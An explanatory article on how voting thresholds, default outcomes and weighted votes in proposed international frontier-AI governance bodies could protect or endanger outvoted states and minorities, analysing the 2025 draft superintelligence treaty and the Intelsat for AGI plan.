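# Safeguards against harm by majorities in proposed international AI governance bodies

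## The proposed bodies and how a majority could do harm through them

International AI governance bodies are existing or proposed organisations through which states jointly decide how anyone may build and use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Existing bodies mostly give advice and hold meetings. Since 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed stronger ones that could limit AI training, inspect data centres, punish violators or build advanced AI jointly. Such bodies usually decide by vote, and the result binds the members who voted against it, so a majority could use the body's powers against everyone else. Vetoes and high voting thresholds make this harder, but they can also prevent a body from acting when it should.

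### Where things stand in December 2026

No worldwide body has binding power over frontier AI. The idea of one goes back at least to spring 2023, when OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. Interest in a single agency faded within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and many analysts came to expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions.

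Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, revived the idea of a single agency in a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

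Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They represent 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, because two of the leaders are Finnish and one, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed what appears to be the same call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

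No French name appears on the official launch list, and Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. However, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) described an emerging alliance between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway, and President Emmanuel Macron was pressing for stronger controls that same week.

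The call is an appeal and does not establish any body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call leaves the agency, the thresholds and any testing regime to later negotiation. The signatories also did not state who would hold a seat, how many votes a decision would need, or whether any state could block a decision.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a UN Security Council meeting on AI held two days after the launch. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The two leading AI powers disagreed there about global governance. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, warned against moving toward it, and Donald Trump had already told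 the General Assembly that Washington would oppose a "globalist scheme of control". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a "consensus-based" global framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The term "consensus-based" is the closest either power has come to proposing a voting rule. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so China could block any decision, even one that every other member supported. However, Fu may have been describing how states should negotiate the framework, not how its members would later vote.

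The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six US companies signed a White House accord with four commitments on internal controls and outside assessment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, these go little further than what the companies were already doing. France then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with companies and civil society groups, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. On new institutions, they agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para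 impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman suggested on 30 November that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would evolve, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each one. Trager (2026) argued for a standards body that governments could set up within months by a summit declaration, without a treaty. That article, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, is the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December.

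### Four kinds of body

The proposals differ most in how much power they would hand over.

Standards and verification agencies are the most common kind of proposed body. Examples include the institution in the Stubb–Støre call and the "technology stability" body that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed. In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also called for a body of this kind to set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

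An agency of this kind could do a lot of damage even if its formal powers look weak. Trager's would have no inspectors. It would check whether each state's published laws meet the common standards, certify the states that pass and list those that fail. Members would then refuse to trade AI technology with the listed states. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force doesn't inspect banks either. It blacklists countries, and banks elsewhere often stop doing business there altogether because they fear fines. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions now promise to follow its standards, including some 160 that are not members. Trager presents this reach as the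 reason to copy the design, but a listed state would see it as a danger.

Agreements to prohibit superintelligence go further. They would ban AI training above a compute threshold, an amount of computation that marks a training run as too dangerous to allow or as large enough to need monitoring. The 2025 draft superintelligence treaty and a later draft agreement between the United States and China are the detailed examples. There is some public pressure for such a step. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records one appeal, and the Team Human campaign, which more than 60 online creators launched in October, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The threshold in a prohibition cannot be permanent, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability needs. Somebody must be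 able to lower it, and that power usually includes the power to raise it.

In joint development projects, states would pool money and computers to build advanced AI themselves. Bengio and researchers at several European universities wrote a blueprint for such a project among "mid-sized economies", which the Paris Peace Forum (2025) backed. They argue that countries without their own frontier models must otherwise choose between dependence and weakness. The Intelsat for AGI plan, named after the satellite consortium that governments founded in the 1960s, is more ambitious. Here the members would own the dangerous AI and would have to decide when to release it, what it should value and who gets the proceeds.

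Citizens' assemblies are panels of ordinary people chosen by lottery. They would normally only advise, though a treaty could give their advice some legal weight.

Seven powers matter for the question of harm, and no proposal needs all of them.

| Power | What a vote would settle | Where it would most likely sit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting compute thresholds | How large a training run may be before monitoring or a ban applies | Prohibition agreements, some standards agencies |
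| Inspecting | Whose data centres inspectors enter and what they may see there | Verification agencies, prohibition agreements |
| Sanctioning | Which states lose trade, chips or membership rights | Standards agencies, prohibition agreements |
| Approving force | Whether members may sabotage or attack a forbidden data centre | Prohibition agreements |
| Deploying models | When a jointly built system goes into use, and for which tasks | Joint projects |
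| Choosing values | The content of the model specification, the written statement of the values and rules that an AI system learns to follow | Joint projects, with assemblies as advisers |
| Sharing benefits | Who gets access, revenue and know-how | Joint projects, some standards agencies |

### What counts as majority-driven harm

Majority-driven harm is serious harm to some people or states that a body authorises by a valid vote under its own rules. This excludes actions a government takes alone, without a vote by an international body. For example, SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. The definition also excludes an inspector falsifying a report, which breaks the rules, and a state losing a vote on reporting formats, which isn't serious harm. It is less clear whether a state suffers serious harm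 when its companies must stop a profitable training run. Its government would certainly call that harm, and a government that believes it is winning the AI race would call it grave harm.

The definition also applies whether or not the decision was right. A body may authorise serious harm for good reasons, so safeguards cannot simply be rules that make such decisions impossible.

**A risk imposed on everyone.** Suppose 100 states vote on raising a compute threshold to allow larger training runs. Sixty of them have AI industries and would each gain 2 units of benefit. The larger runs might cause a catastrophe, and the expected loss from this is 1.5 units for every state. Each of the sixty has a net gain of 0.5 units and each of the other forty loses 1.5, so the measure passes by 60 votes to 40, although the world as a whole loses 30 units. The numbers are invented, but in general a majority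 will accept a shared risk whenever its own gain exceeds its own share of the expected loss. The sixty need not wish the others harm. They may also believe that the risk is smaller than the forty think it is. In AI, this is perhaps the more likely way for such a vote to happen, because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

**Exclusion of a bloc.** A majority could write a safety standard that its own members already meet and a rival bloc could not meet for years, then cut off the supply of chips and models to every state that fails it. China already makes a similar complaint about Pax Silica, a US initiative to make Western chip supply chains less dependent on China. Fu told the Security Council that "exclusive small circles" force countries to pick sides, according to The Irish Times. Exclusion can also be used against strong states. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose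 commentary PYMNTS summarised, want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests, which would mainly affect American and Chinese companies. Exclusion is hard to guard against because a fair sanction on a reckless state and a pretext for crippling a competitor can have the same wording and pass by the same vote.

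**Force against a non-party.** Suppose a non-party, meaning a state that has not joined the treaty, runs a data centre above the threshold, and the members vote to destroy it. Neither the people who live next to the site nor their government had any say. The attack may have been the lesser evil if the training run really did threaten everyone, but the members may also have misread the intelligence and started a war over a training run that posed no such threat.

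**Persecution inside a member state.** Suppose the members of a joint project vote to let each government use the shared model for its own policing, and one government uses it to identify followers of a banned religion from phone records. The vote could be unanimous if the other states want the same freedom at home. A safeguard based only on states' votes would not protect the religious minority, because no state would have been outvoted.

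That last case depends on the distinction between minorities of states and minorities of people. The United States and China are a minority of states, and would hold 2 of 193 votes in a UN-wide body with one vote per state, although they produced most of the notable AI models. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* cites a Stanford count of 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones. Small and poor states can also be a minority in a body that wrote its rules before they joined. The Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 member countries, requires new members to endorse principles that many of them had no part in drafting.

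Minorities within states have a different problem, because a government casts one vote for its whole population, including the people it mistreats. The Roma, for example, live in many European states but are a majority in none, so they have no government to vote for them. Existing AI forums do little to fill this gap. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN's AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July 2026, has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Amazon, but none from civil society. Extra votes or a veto for small states would do little for these minorities, and a veto could make things worse for them if their own government gained it.

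### The classic worry and its converse

James Madison gave the standard statement of the problem in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), while arguing for the US Constitution. He wrote that popular governments too often settle matters by "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority" and ignore justice and the rights of the smaller party. He worried less about a minority with bad aims, since the rest can outvote it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill adopted the phrase "tyranny of the majority" and applied it to social pressure as well as laws.

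Madison's remedy was a large republic, which contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. Applied to AI, this argument favours a universal body over a club of like-minded states. It is weaker here than it was for Madison because, on frontier AI, the world may divide into only a few camps, such as states that have leading AI companies, states that depend on them and states that fear them. A larger body also has more difficulty reaching agreement. Stokel-Walker reported that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

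Rules that protect a minority can also let it harm the majority. In *Federalist* No. 58, Madison granted that requiring more than a majority for decisions might shield some interests, but objected that "the power would be transferred to the minority". In a council of 20 states that needs 15 votes to act, the blocking minority, meaning the smallest group that can stop a decision, is six. Whether those six protect people or endanger them depends on what happens by default if the vote fails. If training is forbidden until the council permits it, six cautious states can keep a dangerous system from being built. If training is allowed until the council forbids it, six states that profit from such a system can keep all the others exposed to it. The second default is in force today, since no international rule yet forbids any training run.

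## Majority and supermajority thresholds

The simplest way to protect a minority is to require more votes to pass a measure. Take a council of n members with one vote each, in which a measure needs k votes to pass. The measure fails if at least n − k + 1 members don't vote for it, so this is the size of the blocking minority. A smaller group can be outvoted however strongly it objects, so the largest group that the rest can harm by a valid vote has n − k members. In a council of 15, that group has 7 members if a measure needs 8 votes. Raising the threshold to 10 votes reduces it to 5 and lets any 6 members block a measure.

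| Votes needed to pass | Blocking minority | Largest group that can lose the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | 7 |
| 10 (two thirds) | 6 | 5 |
| 12 (four fifths) | 4 | 3 |
| 15 (unanimity) | 1 | 0 |

In a 15-member body, a bloc of four states gains nothing when the requirement rises from 8 votes to 10, because the other 11 members can still pass a proposal without it. The bloc gains the power to block when the requirement rises from 11 to 12. A two-thirds rule, which requires 10 votes here, may therefore protect a particular group no better than a simple majority rule. These figures assume that the threshold is based on all 15 members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Some bodies count only members who are present and voting, in which case an absent opponent does not help block a proposal.

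### How high the threshold should be

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which threshold a person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. They weighed two costs. External costs are the harm a member can expect from decisions that others take against its wishes. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, where each member can block any decision that would hurt it. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to collect enough votes. These rise with the threshold, and rise steeply near unanimity because each of the last few members can hold out for a concession. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. In this account, one half has no special standing, and a group should set higher thresholds for decisions that could do more harm.

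In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae proposed that a member who cannot foresee its own future interests should want to be on the losing side as rarely as possible. A member loses when a measure passes against its wishes or when a measure it wanted fails. Fellow political scientist Michael Taylor proved that same year that simple majority rule makes such losses rarest. If x of n members favour a measure, passing it disappoints n − x members and rejecting it disappoints x, so the group should pass it exactly when x is more than half of n. Any other threshold will sometimes disappoint the larger side.

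The result depends on strong assumptions: members' positions are independent of one another, each member has the same chance of favouring a proposal, both kinds of loss are equally bad, and reaching a decision takes no time or resources.

*Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (Malyshev, 2019) drops the assumption of equal stakes. In its model, members vote on a series of random proposals, and each member supports those that benefit them. Let G be the average gain of a member who benefits and L the average loss of a member who suffers. When x of n members benefit, the expected total effect is xG − (n − x)L. This is positive only if x/n exceeds L/(G + L), so that fraction is the best threshold. It is one half when average losses and gains are equal, as in Rae and Taylor's result, and two thirds when losses are twice as large as gains. In a council of 15, the best rule is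 unanimity once the average loss exceeds 14 times the average gain, because one member's expected loss then outweighs the expected gains of the other 14.

In the earlier example of a risk imposed on everyone, sixty states each gained a net 0.5 units and forty each lost 1.5, so the formula gives a threshold of 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or three quarters. A body that regularly faced such proposals should require more than 75 votes out of 100, and under that rule the sixty states' proposal would have failed.

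A threshold that is too low can leave a group worse off than if it had never voted. In Malyshev's example, 21 members decide by simple majority on proposals that are moderately harmful on average. Some of these proposals still win a majority by chance, and the members who lose then lose more than the others gain. Malyshev calls the range of conditions in which this happens a "pit of losses". Raising the threshold makes the pit narrower and shallower, according to *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (2018), but members then gain less when most proposals are good, because some good proposals fail. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar trade-off, in which the drawback of a high threshold is the time spent bargaining.

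### The trade-off between states

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, applied this reasoning to international bodies and concluded that every major voting system in use is unsatisfactory. They blame this on the difficulty of designing a rule that permits efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, more than on the great powers or weak international law. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises their prediction that states with similar interests will accept lower thresholds, since they have less to fear from one another. They predict the same of states that give more weight to the future, which tend to be richer.

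By this logic, a club of rich AI-importing countries with similar concerns could decide by simple majority, while a body that also included the United States, China and many poor countries would need a higher threshold. The differences among the wider body's members would increase both the risk of harm to outvoted members and the difficulty of reaching agreement, the two problems that the threshold is supposed to balance.

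Posner and Sykes's remedy is quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price rises with the square of the number bought. A state facing a grave loss could outvote several states with little at stake. They admit the idea may be too new to adopt soon. It would also favour rich states unless every member started with the same budget.

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) classifies 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 by the voting rule their highest body originally used for ordinary decisions of substance. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes. The majority category includes both simple majorities and supermajorities, so readers cannot tell from the 45% how many organisations protect minorities with a two-thirds rule.

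Blake and Payton estimated that an organisation with five founding members had about an even chance of choosing unanimity. With 15 founders the chance was about a quarter, and with more than 40 it was close to zero. But dealing with security raised the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. A worldwide agency for frontier AI would be very large and would deal with security, so its voting rule is hard to predict from past practice. The IAEA is perhaps the nearest precedent. According to Forethought, its 35-member board decides most matters by simple majority but requires a two-thirds majority to approve its budget and choose its director-general.

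Unanimity may be common partly because nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models states that follow a decision only if doing so is in their interest, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. This matters for AI because a few states control most of the advanced chips and leading companies. Fifty states could outvote the United States on a ban on AI training, but the vote would protect nobody if the United States ignored it.

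### When the case for simple majority fails

Rae and Taylor count how many members lose but ignore how much each one loses. Malyshev's formula includes the size of losses, but it averages them over many proposals, which handles rare catastrophes poorly. Suppose that members who benefit always gain 1 unit, while each loser loses 1 unit in 99 proposals out of 100 and 1,000 units in the remaining one. If about the same number of members lose each time, the average loss is about 11 units, and the formula gives a threshold of about 92%, or 14 votes out of 15. Considered separately, the routine proposals need only 8 votes and the dangerous one needs all 15. A single threshold would therefore obstruct routine proposals and still let 14 states impose the catastrophe on the fifteenth. An average also assumes that later gains can make up for earlier losses, which is false if the loss is human extinction.

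A catastrophe from AI would probably also harm the states that voted for the risky measure. They would have voted for it because they misjudged the risk, and a high threshold then helps only if some members judge better than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a training run is too dangerous and that each of 15 states has an 80% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If the states make their mistakes independently, permission passes with a probability of 99.6% when it needs 8 votes, 94% when it needs 10, 65% when it needs 12 and 3.5% when it needs all 15. If all 15 rely on a single laboratory's evaluation and so reach the same conclusion, the probability is 80% at every threshold. Independent sources of evidence may therefore matter as much as the number of votes required.

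The assumption that anyone may be on the losing side next time can also fail. Imagine a council with a bloc of nine and a bloc of six that disagree on every question. Under simple majority the six lose every vote. The rule still minimizes the total number of losses, as Rae and Taylor argue, because the alternative would disappoint nine members each time. But each member's reason to accept the rule was that its own losses would be rare, and for the six this is no longer true. This is a realistic worry for frontier AI, where the states with leading AI companies may oppose the states without them year after year. Requiring ten votes would protect the six, but if one of them changed sides, the other five would lose that protection.

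Whether a supermajority requirement protects a lasting minority depends on who holds the seats, and a treaty can set that in a different article from the one on voting.

### The September 2025 draft treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book, includes specific voting rules. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, an executive council and a technical secretariat.

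The council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members the conference would elect to two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. A measure could pass by eight votes to seven even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all opposed it. The Security Council also has 15 members, but it needs nine votes to act, and any of the same five states can veto a substantive decision.

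A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, is two thirds of the council, or ten members. When the secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards, the council first seeks consensus. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members "present and voting". If only ten members attend and all vote, six of them, or 40% of the council, can pass a change. Abstentions could lower that number further, because international bodies usually treat members who abstain as not voting. If three of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough. The ten elected members could also form a quorum without any of the five major powers.

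The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and the council could raise or lower that limit by this procedure. It could also change how large a group of chips must be before it is monitored, and which research is forbidden.

Two features make a surprise decision by six states less likely. The proposal must come from the secretariat, whose director-general needs a two-thirds vote of the council to take office, and the council needs a quorum to decide anything. If six members stay away, the remaining nine are too few for a quorum, so six determined opponents can block a measure that the other nine support. The same six would lose if they attended and voted no. A surprise decision is therefore mainly a danger to members who are indifferent, slow or unable to send a delegate within a day. However, a boycott also stops all of the council's other work, including decisions that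 the boycotting states may need.

A challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, needs "a majority of the Executive Council". This most naturally means eight of the 15 members, although the article on the council's procedure refers only to "a majority". The phrase "present and voting" appears only in the procedure for the secretariat's proposals. Nearly everything else also passes by majority, including finding a state in violation, ordering it to give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions and recommending that members use force. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one member's territory, but a majority can change that limit, so eight states could subject a rival to constant inspections.

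The *Tentative Draft* lets the council authorise exceptions to the training limit, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, if two thirds agree and the director-general considers the activity safe. Raising the limit for everyone needs only a majority of those present and voting, so a broad relaxation of the ban is easier to pass than a narrow one. A state that lost a vote on a medical exception could press the secretariat to propose a higher general limit instead.

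The draft does not set out the annexes in full, which adds further uncertainty. Annex A is supposed to settle how regions share the ten elected seats, so it will largely determine which blocs can reach eight votes. The conference adopts and revises annexes on the council's recommendation, but the draft does not give a threshold for the conference's vote. If an ordinary majority of those present were enough, 26 states could approve a new distribution of seats in a treaty with 100 members, where a quorum would be 51. The council's majority would have to recommend the change first, but this requirement would do little to protect a minority from that same majority.

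Changing the treaty's articles is far harder. At least a third of the members must support considering an amendment, and every member must then accept it. The council can also recommend an amendment, which takes effect if no member rejects it within 90 days. Both routes let a single state block the change. The draft requires an amendment for any change to voting procedures, so a majority alone could not lower the thresholds that restrain it. However, the unanimity rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the six-vote problem proved serious, one state that benefited from it could block a fix.

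The draft requires a majority for technical definitions and unanimity for changes of purpose, but it does not say who decides which category a proposal falls into. Raising the training limit tenfold might count as either. The council would probably decide by majority vote, which would let a majority determine when unanimity is required.

### What happens when a vote fails

A high threshold protects people only if the default outcome is safe, as the earlier example of a 20-state council showed. *The Calculus of Consent* treats a member as secure under unanimity because no collective decision can harm it, but a state can also be harmed when the group fails to stop someone else.

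A hypothetical council of 15 members needs ten votes to act, and a company wants to begin a large training run. One treaty bans training unless the council permits it, while another allows training unless the council bans it. The members hold the same opinions in both cases, and all of them vote.

| Members who think the run is too dangerous | Banned unless 10 vote to permit | Allowed unless 10 vote to ban |
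|---|---|---|
| 5 | Goes ahead, 10 votes to permit | Goes ahead, 5 votes to ban |
| 6 | Stays banned, 9 votes to permit | Goes ahead, 6 votes to ban |
| 9 | Stays banned, 6 votes to permit | Goes ahead, 9 votes to ban |
| 10 | Stays banned, 5 votes to permit | Banned, 10 votes to ban |

When six to nine members are worried, the default outcome determines whether the run proceeds. In the third row, nine of the 15 states believe that the run could be catastrophic, but it still proceeds under the second treaty.

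The higher the voting threshold, the more often the default decides the outcome. In a council of n members with a threshold of k votes, the default applies whenever neither side can collect k votes, which is true for 2k − n − 1 of the possible vote splits. In a council of 15, that is none of the splits at a threshold of 8 votes, four at 10, eight at 12 and fourteen at 15. A simple majority gives the same result under both defaults if the number of members is odd and nobody abstains. Supermajorities always favour the side that benefits from inaction.

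The two treaties would be equally protective if the second let six members impose a ban, because among 15 members, requiring ten votes to permit training has the same effect as letting six votes forbid it. Malyshev's formula gives the same result. If permitting a dangerous run would harm each loser ten times as much as it benefits each winner, permission should require more than 10/11 of the votes, or 14 out of 15. If training is already allowed and a ban would benefit each winner ten times as much as it harms each loser, the ban should need only more than 1/11 of the votes, or two out of 15. In both cases, two worried states can prevent the run. Negotiators might accept the 14-vote requirement much more readily, because it sounds cautious, while a two-vote ban sounds like minority rule.

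Giving so few states this power is risky. They might use it to hold back a competitor, extract payment for their consent, or block a system that would save many lives. But a delay is usually easier to reverse than a catastrophe, which favours banning dangerous training by default. This argument weakens if a state outside the treaty is racing ahead, because the members' delay might then let a less careful developer take the lead.

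Some existing treaties let a decision take effect unless members reject it, so that a small group cannot obstruct it. At the World Trade Organization, according to Forethought, a final ruling in a dispute takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus, so the losing state cannot block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI agency could copy this rule. A state's allies would then find it hard to block an inspection of its secret data centre, but a weak state would also find it hard to stop an abusive inspection.

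The *Tentative Draft* sets a different default for each size of training run. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations unless the agency relaxes the rule. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must be reported in advance and are approved automatically if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the review as often as it likes, so it can avoid accidental approvals if its staff keep up with the reports. Smaller runs need no permission.

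When a member state uses force, the default favours the attacker. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may sabotage or bomb it without a prior vote, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The council needs a majority to find the attack unjustified, so an evenly divided council makes no such finding. Raising this threshold would make it harder to condemn the attacker and would not protect the target.

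The ban on large training runs also becomes less protective as algorithms improve. Lowering the limit permanently takes a council vote, which eight members can defeat by voting no, or six by staying away. The director-general can lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Drafters could correct this by making the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless two thirds of the council, or ten members, voted to keep it where it was. Six cautious states could then ensure that the limit fell on schedule.

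## Weighted votes and separate majorities

A voting threshold limits how large the losing group can be. Treaty drafters can also influence which members are in that group. They can weight votes, usually by contribution, population or ownership, or require a proposal to win separate majorities in two or more groups. Either rule can protect a member that would lose if every state had one vote, but either can also leave a member with votes that never affect the outcome.

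### Votes and voting power

Voting power is how often a member's vote changes the result, and it can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes. A common measure is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. To calculate it, list every group of members that could vote yes together. A member is critical in a group if the group can pass a measure with that member but not without it. If member i is critical in ηᵢ groups, its index is

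βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ),

so the indices of all n members add up to 1.

Suppose a council has four members. A, B and C have 26 votes each, D has 22, and a measure needs 51 of the 100 to pass. Any two of the larger members can pass a measure with their 52 votes, but D and one larger member have only 48. D is therefore never critical, and its index is 0 although it holds 22% of the votes. A is critical in four groups (AB, AC, ABD and ACD), as are B and C in theirs, so each of the three has an index of 4/12, or one third.

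| Votes needed | Who can pass a measure | Index of A, B and C | Index of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Any two of A, B and C | 1/3 each | 0 |
| 67 | Any three members | 1/4 each | 1/4 |
| 75 | A, B and C together | 1/3 each | 0 |

D is as powerful as anyone else at a threshold of 67 votes, but powerless again at 75, because A, B and D have only 74 votes between them. So if negotiators argue over vote shares and settle the threshold later, their choice of threshold could undo the gains they made on shares.

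Luxembourg had a vote but no influence in the 1950s council of what is now the European Union, as Petróczy (2025) recalls in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes, and Luxembourg had one. The other five members had four or two votes each, so any group of them had an even number of votes, and Luxembourg's vote could never raise a total from 11 to 12.

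Petróczy calculated the index for the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Members get votes mainly according to their quotas, or financial stakes. When a decision needs half the votes, the United States has 16.49% of the votes but 23.26% of the power, while the other large members have slightly less power than their share of the votes. The gap between votes and power is smallest when a decision needs 58% or 60% of the votes.

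Major IMF decisions need 85% of the votes. At that threshold the US index drops to 2.91%, the same as the indices of Japan, China and Germany. This is misleading, since only the United States can block such a decision alone. The index treats all groups of members as equally likely, as if each member voted yes or no at random. Very few groups would then reach 85%, and most of those would barely reach it, so losing any large member would defeat the measure. In practice, members negotiate first and often pass measures by a comfortable margin. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a quota increase, according to the IMF (2023). The increase would still have passed without Japan's 6%, but not without the United States' 16%.

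The coin-toss assumption also ignores alliances. If B and C in the four-member council always vote together, their 52 votes decide every question that needs 51, and A becomes as powerless as D. Because states may divide into a few lasting camps on frontier AI, the index is a poor forecast of who will win, though it is still a good way to identify votes that can never matter.

### Weights based on population

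In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose asked how to give all citizens equal influence over a council whose members represent states of different sizes. If each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes, a citizen's vote matters only when the rest of the state splits evenly. In a state of N people who decide independently, the chance of this is about √(2/(πN)), or 0.08% for a million people and 0.008% for 100 million. A citizen of the larger state is a tenth as likely to swing the delegate, so that delegate needs ten times the voting power, although the state has 100 times the people. Penrose's square-root rule is that a state's voting power should be proportional to √N.

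*From a toy model to the double square root voting system* explains that the square root rule applies to voting power rather than to the number of votes. A body that allocates votes by square roots must therefore also choose a passing threshold at which each member's share of power roughly matches its share of votes. Most proposals put this threshold between 60% and 74%.

Giving states voting power in proportion to the square root of their population favours small states more than giving them votes in proportion to population. A hundred states of one million people would together have ten times the power of one state of 100 million. Whether this is fair depends on whether citizens make up their minds independently.

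Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, dropped the assumption that people vote independently of one another. They looked for the weights that bring the council's result closest to a popular vote across all the states. If states are independent of one another, the best weight for each is the expected margin between its majority and its minority, because the delegate's vote also counts for the citizens who disagree with it. When a million people decide by coin toss, the expected margin is only about 800 votes, and it grows with the square root of the population. If a shared belief or influential opinion-makers regularly produce splits of 55% to 45%, the margin is 100,000 votes and grows in proportion to the population, so the weights should too. If the same belief sways people in all the states, almost any weights do equally well.

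The assumption that citizens form their opinions independently is hard to defend for AI, because national media and a large AI industry are likely to push many citizens of a country the same way. This favours weights closer to population. Many governments also don't follow majority opinion at home, and some don't hold free elections, so neither formula would reliably represent their citizens.

### Intelsat for AGI

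William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, set out his "Intelsat for AGI" plan in the organisation's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan allocates votes by ownership. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but he gives exact shares, so readers can work out who could outvote whom.

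The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and companies could buy equity and become non-founding members. Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model. Non-members that respected this limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive some equity, access to AI services and certain promises about their sovereignty.

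| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Yes for countries, no for companies |

The qualifying countries share half of the 10% equally and the other half according to population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 percentage points from the equally shared half.

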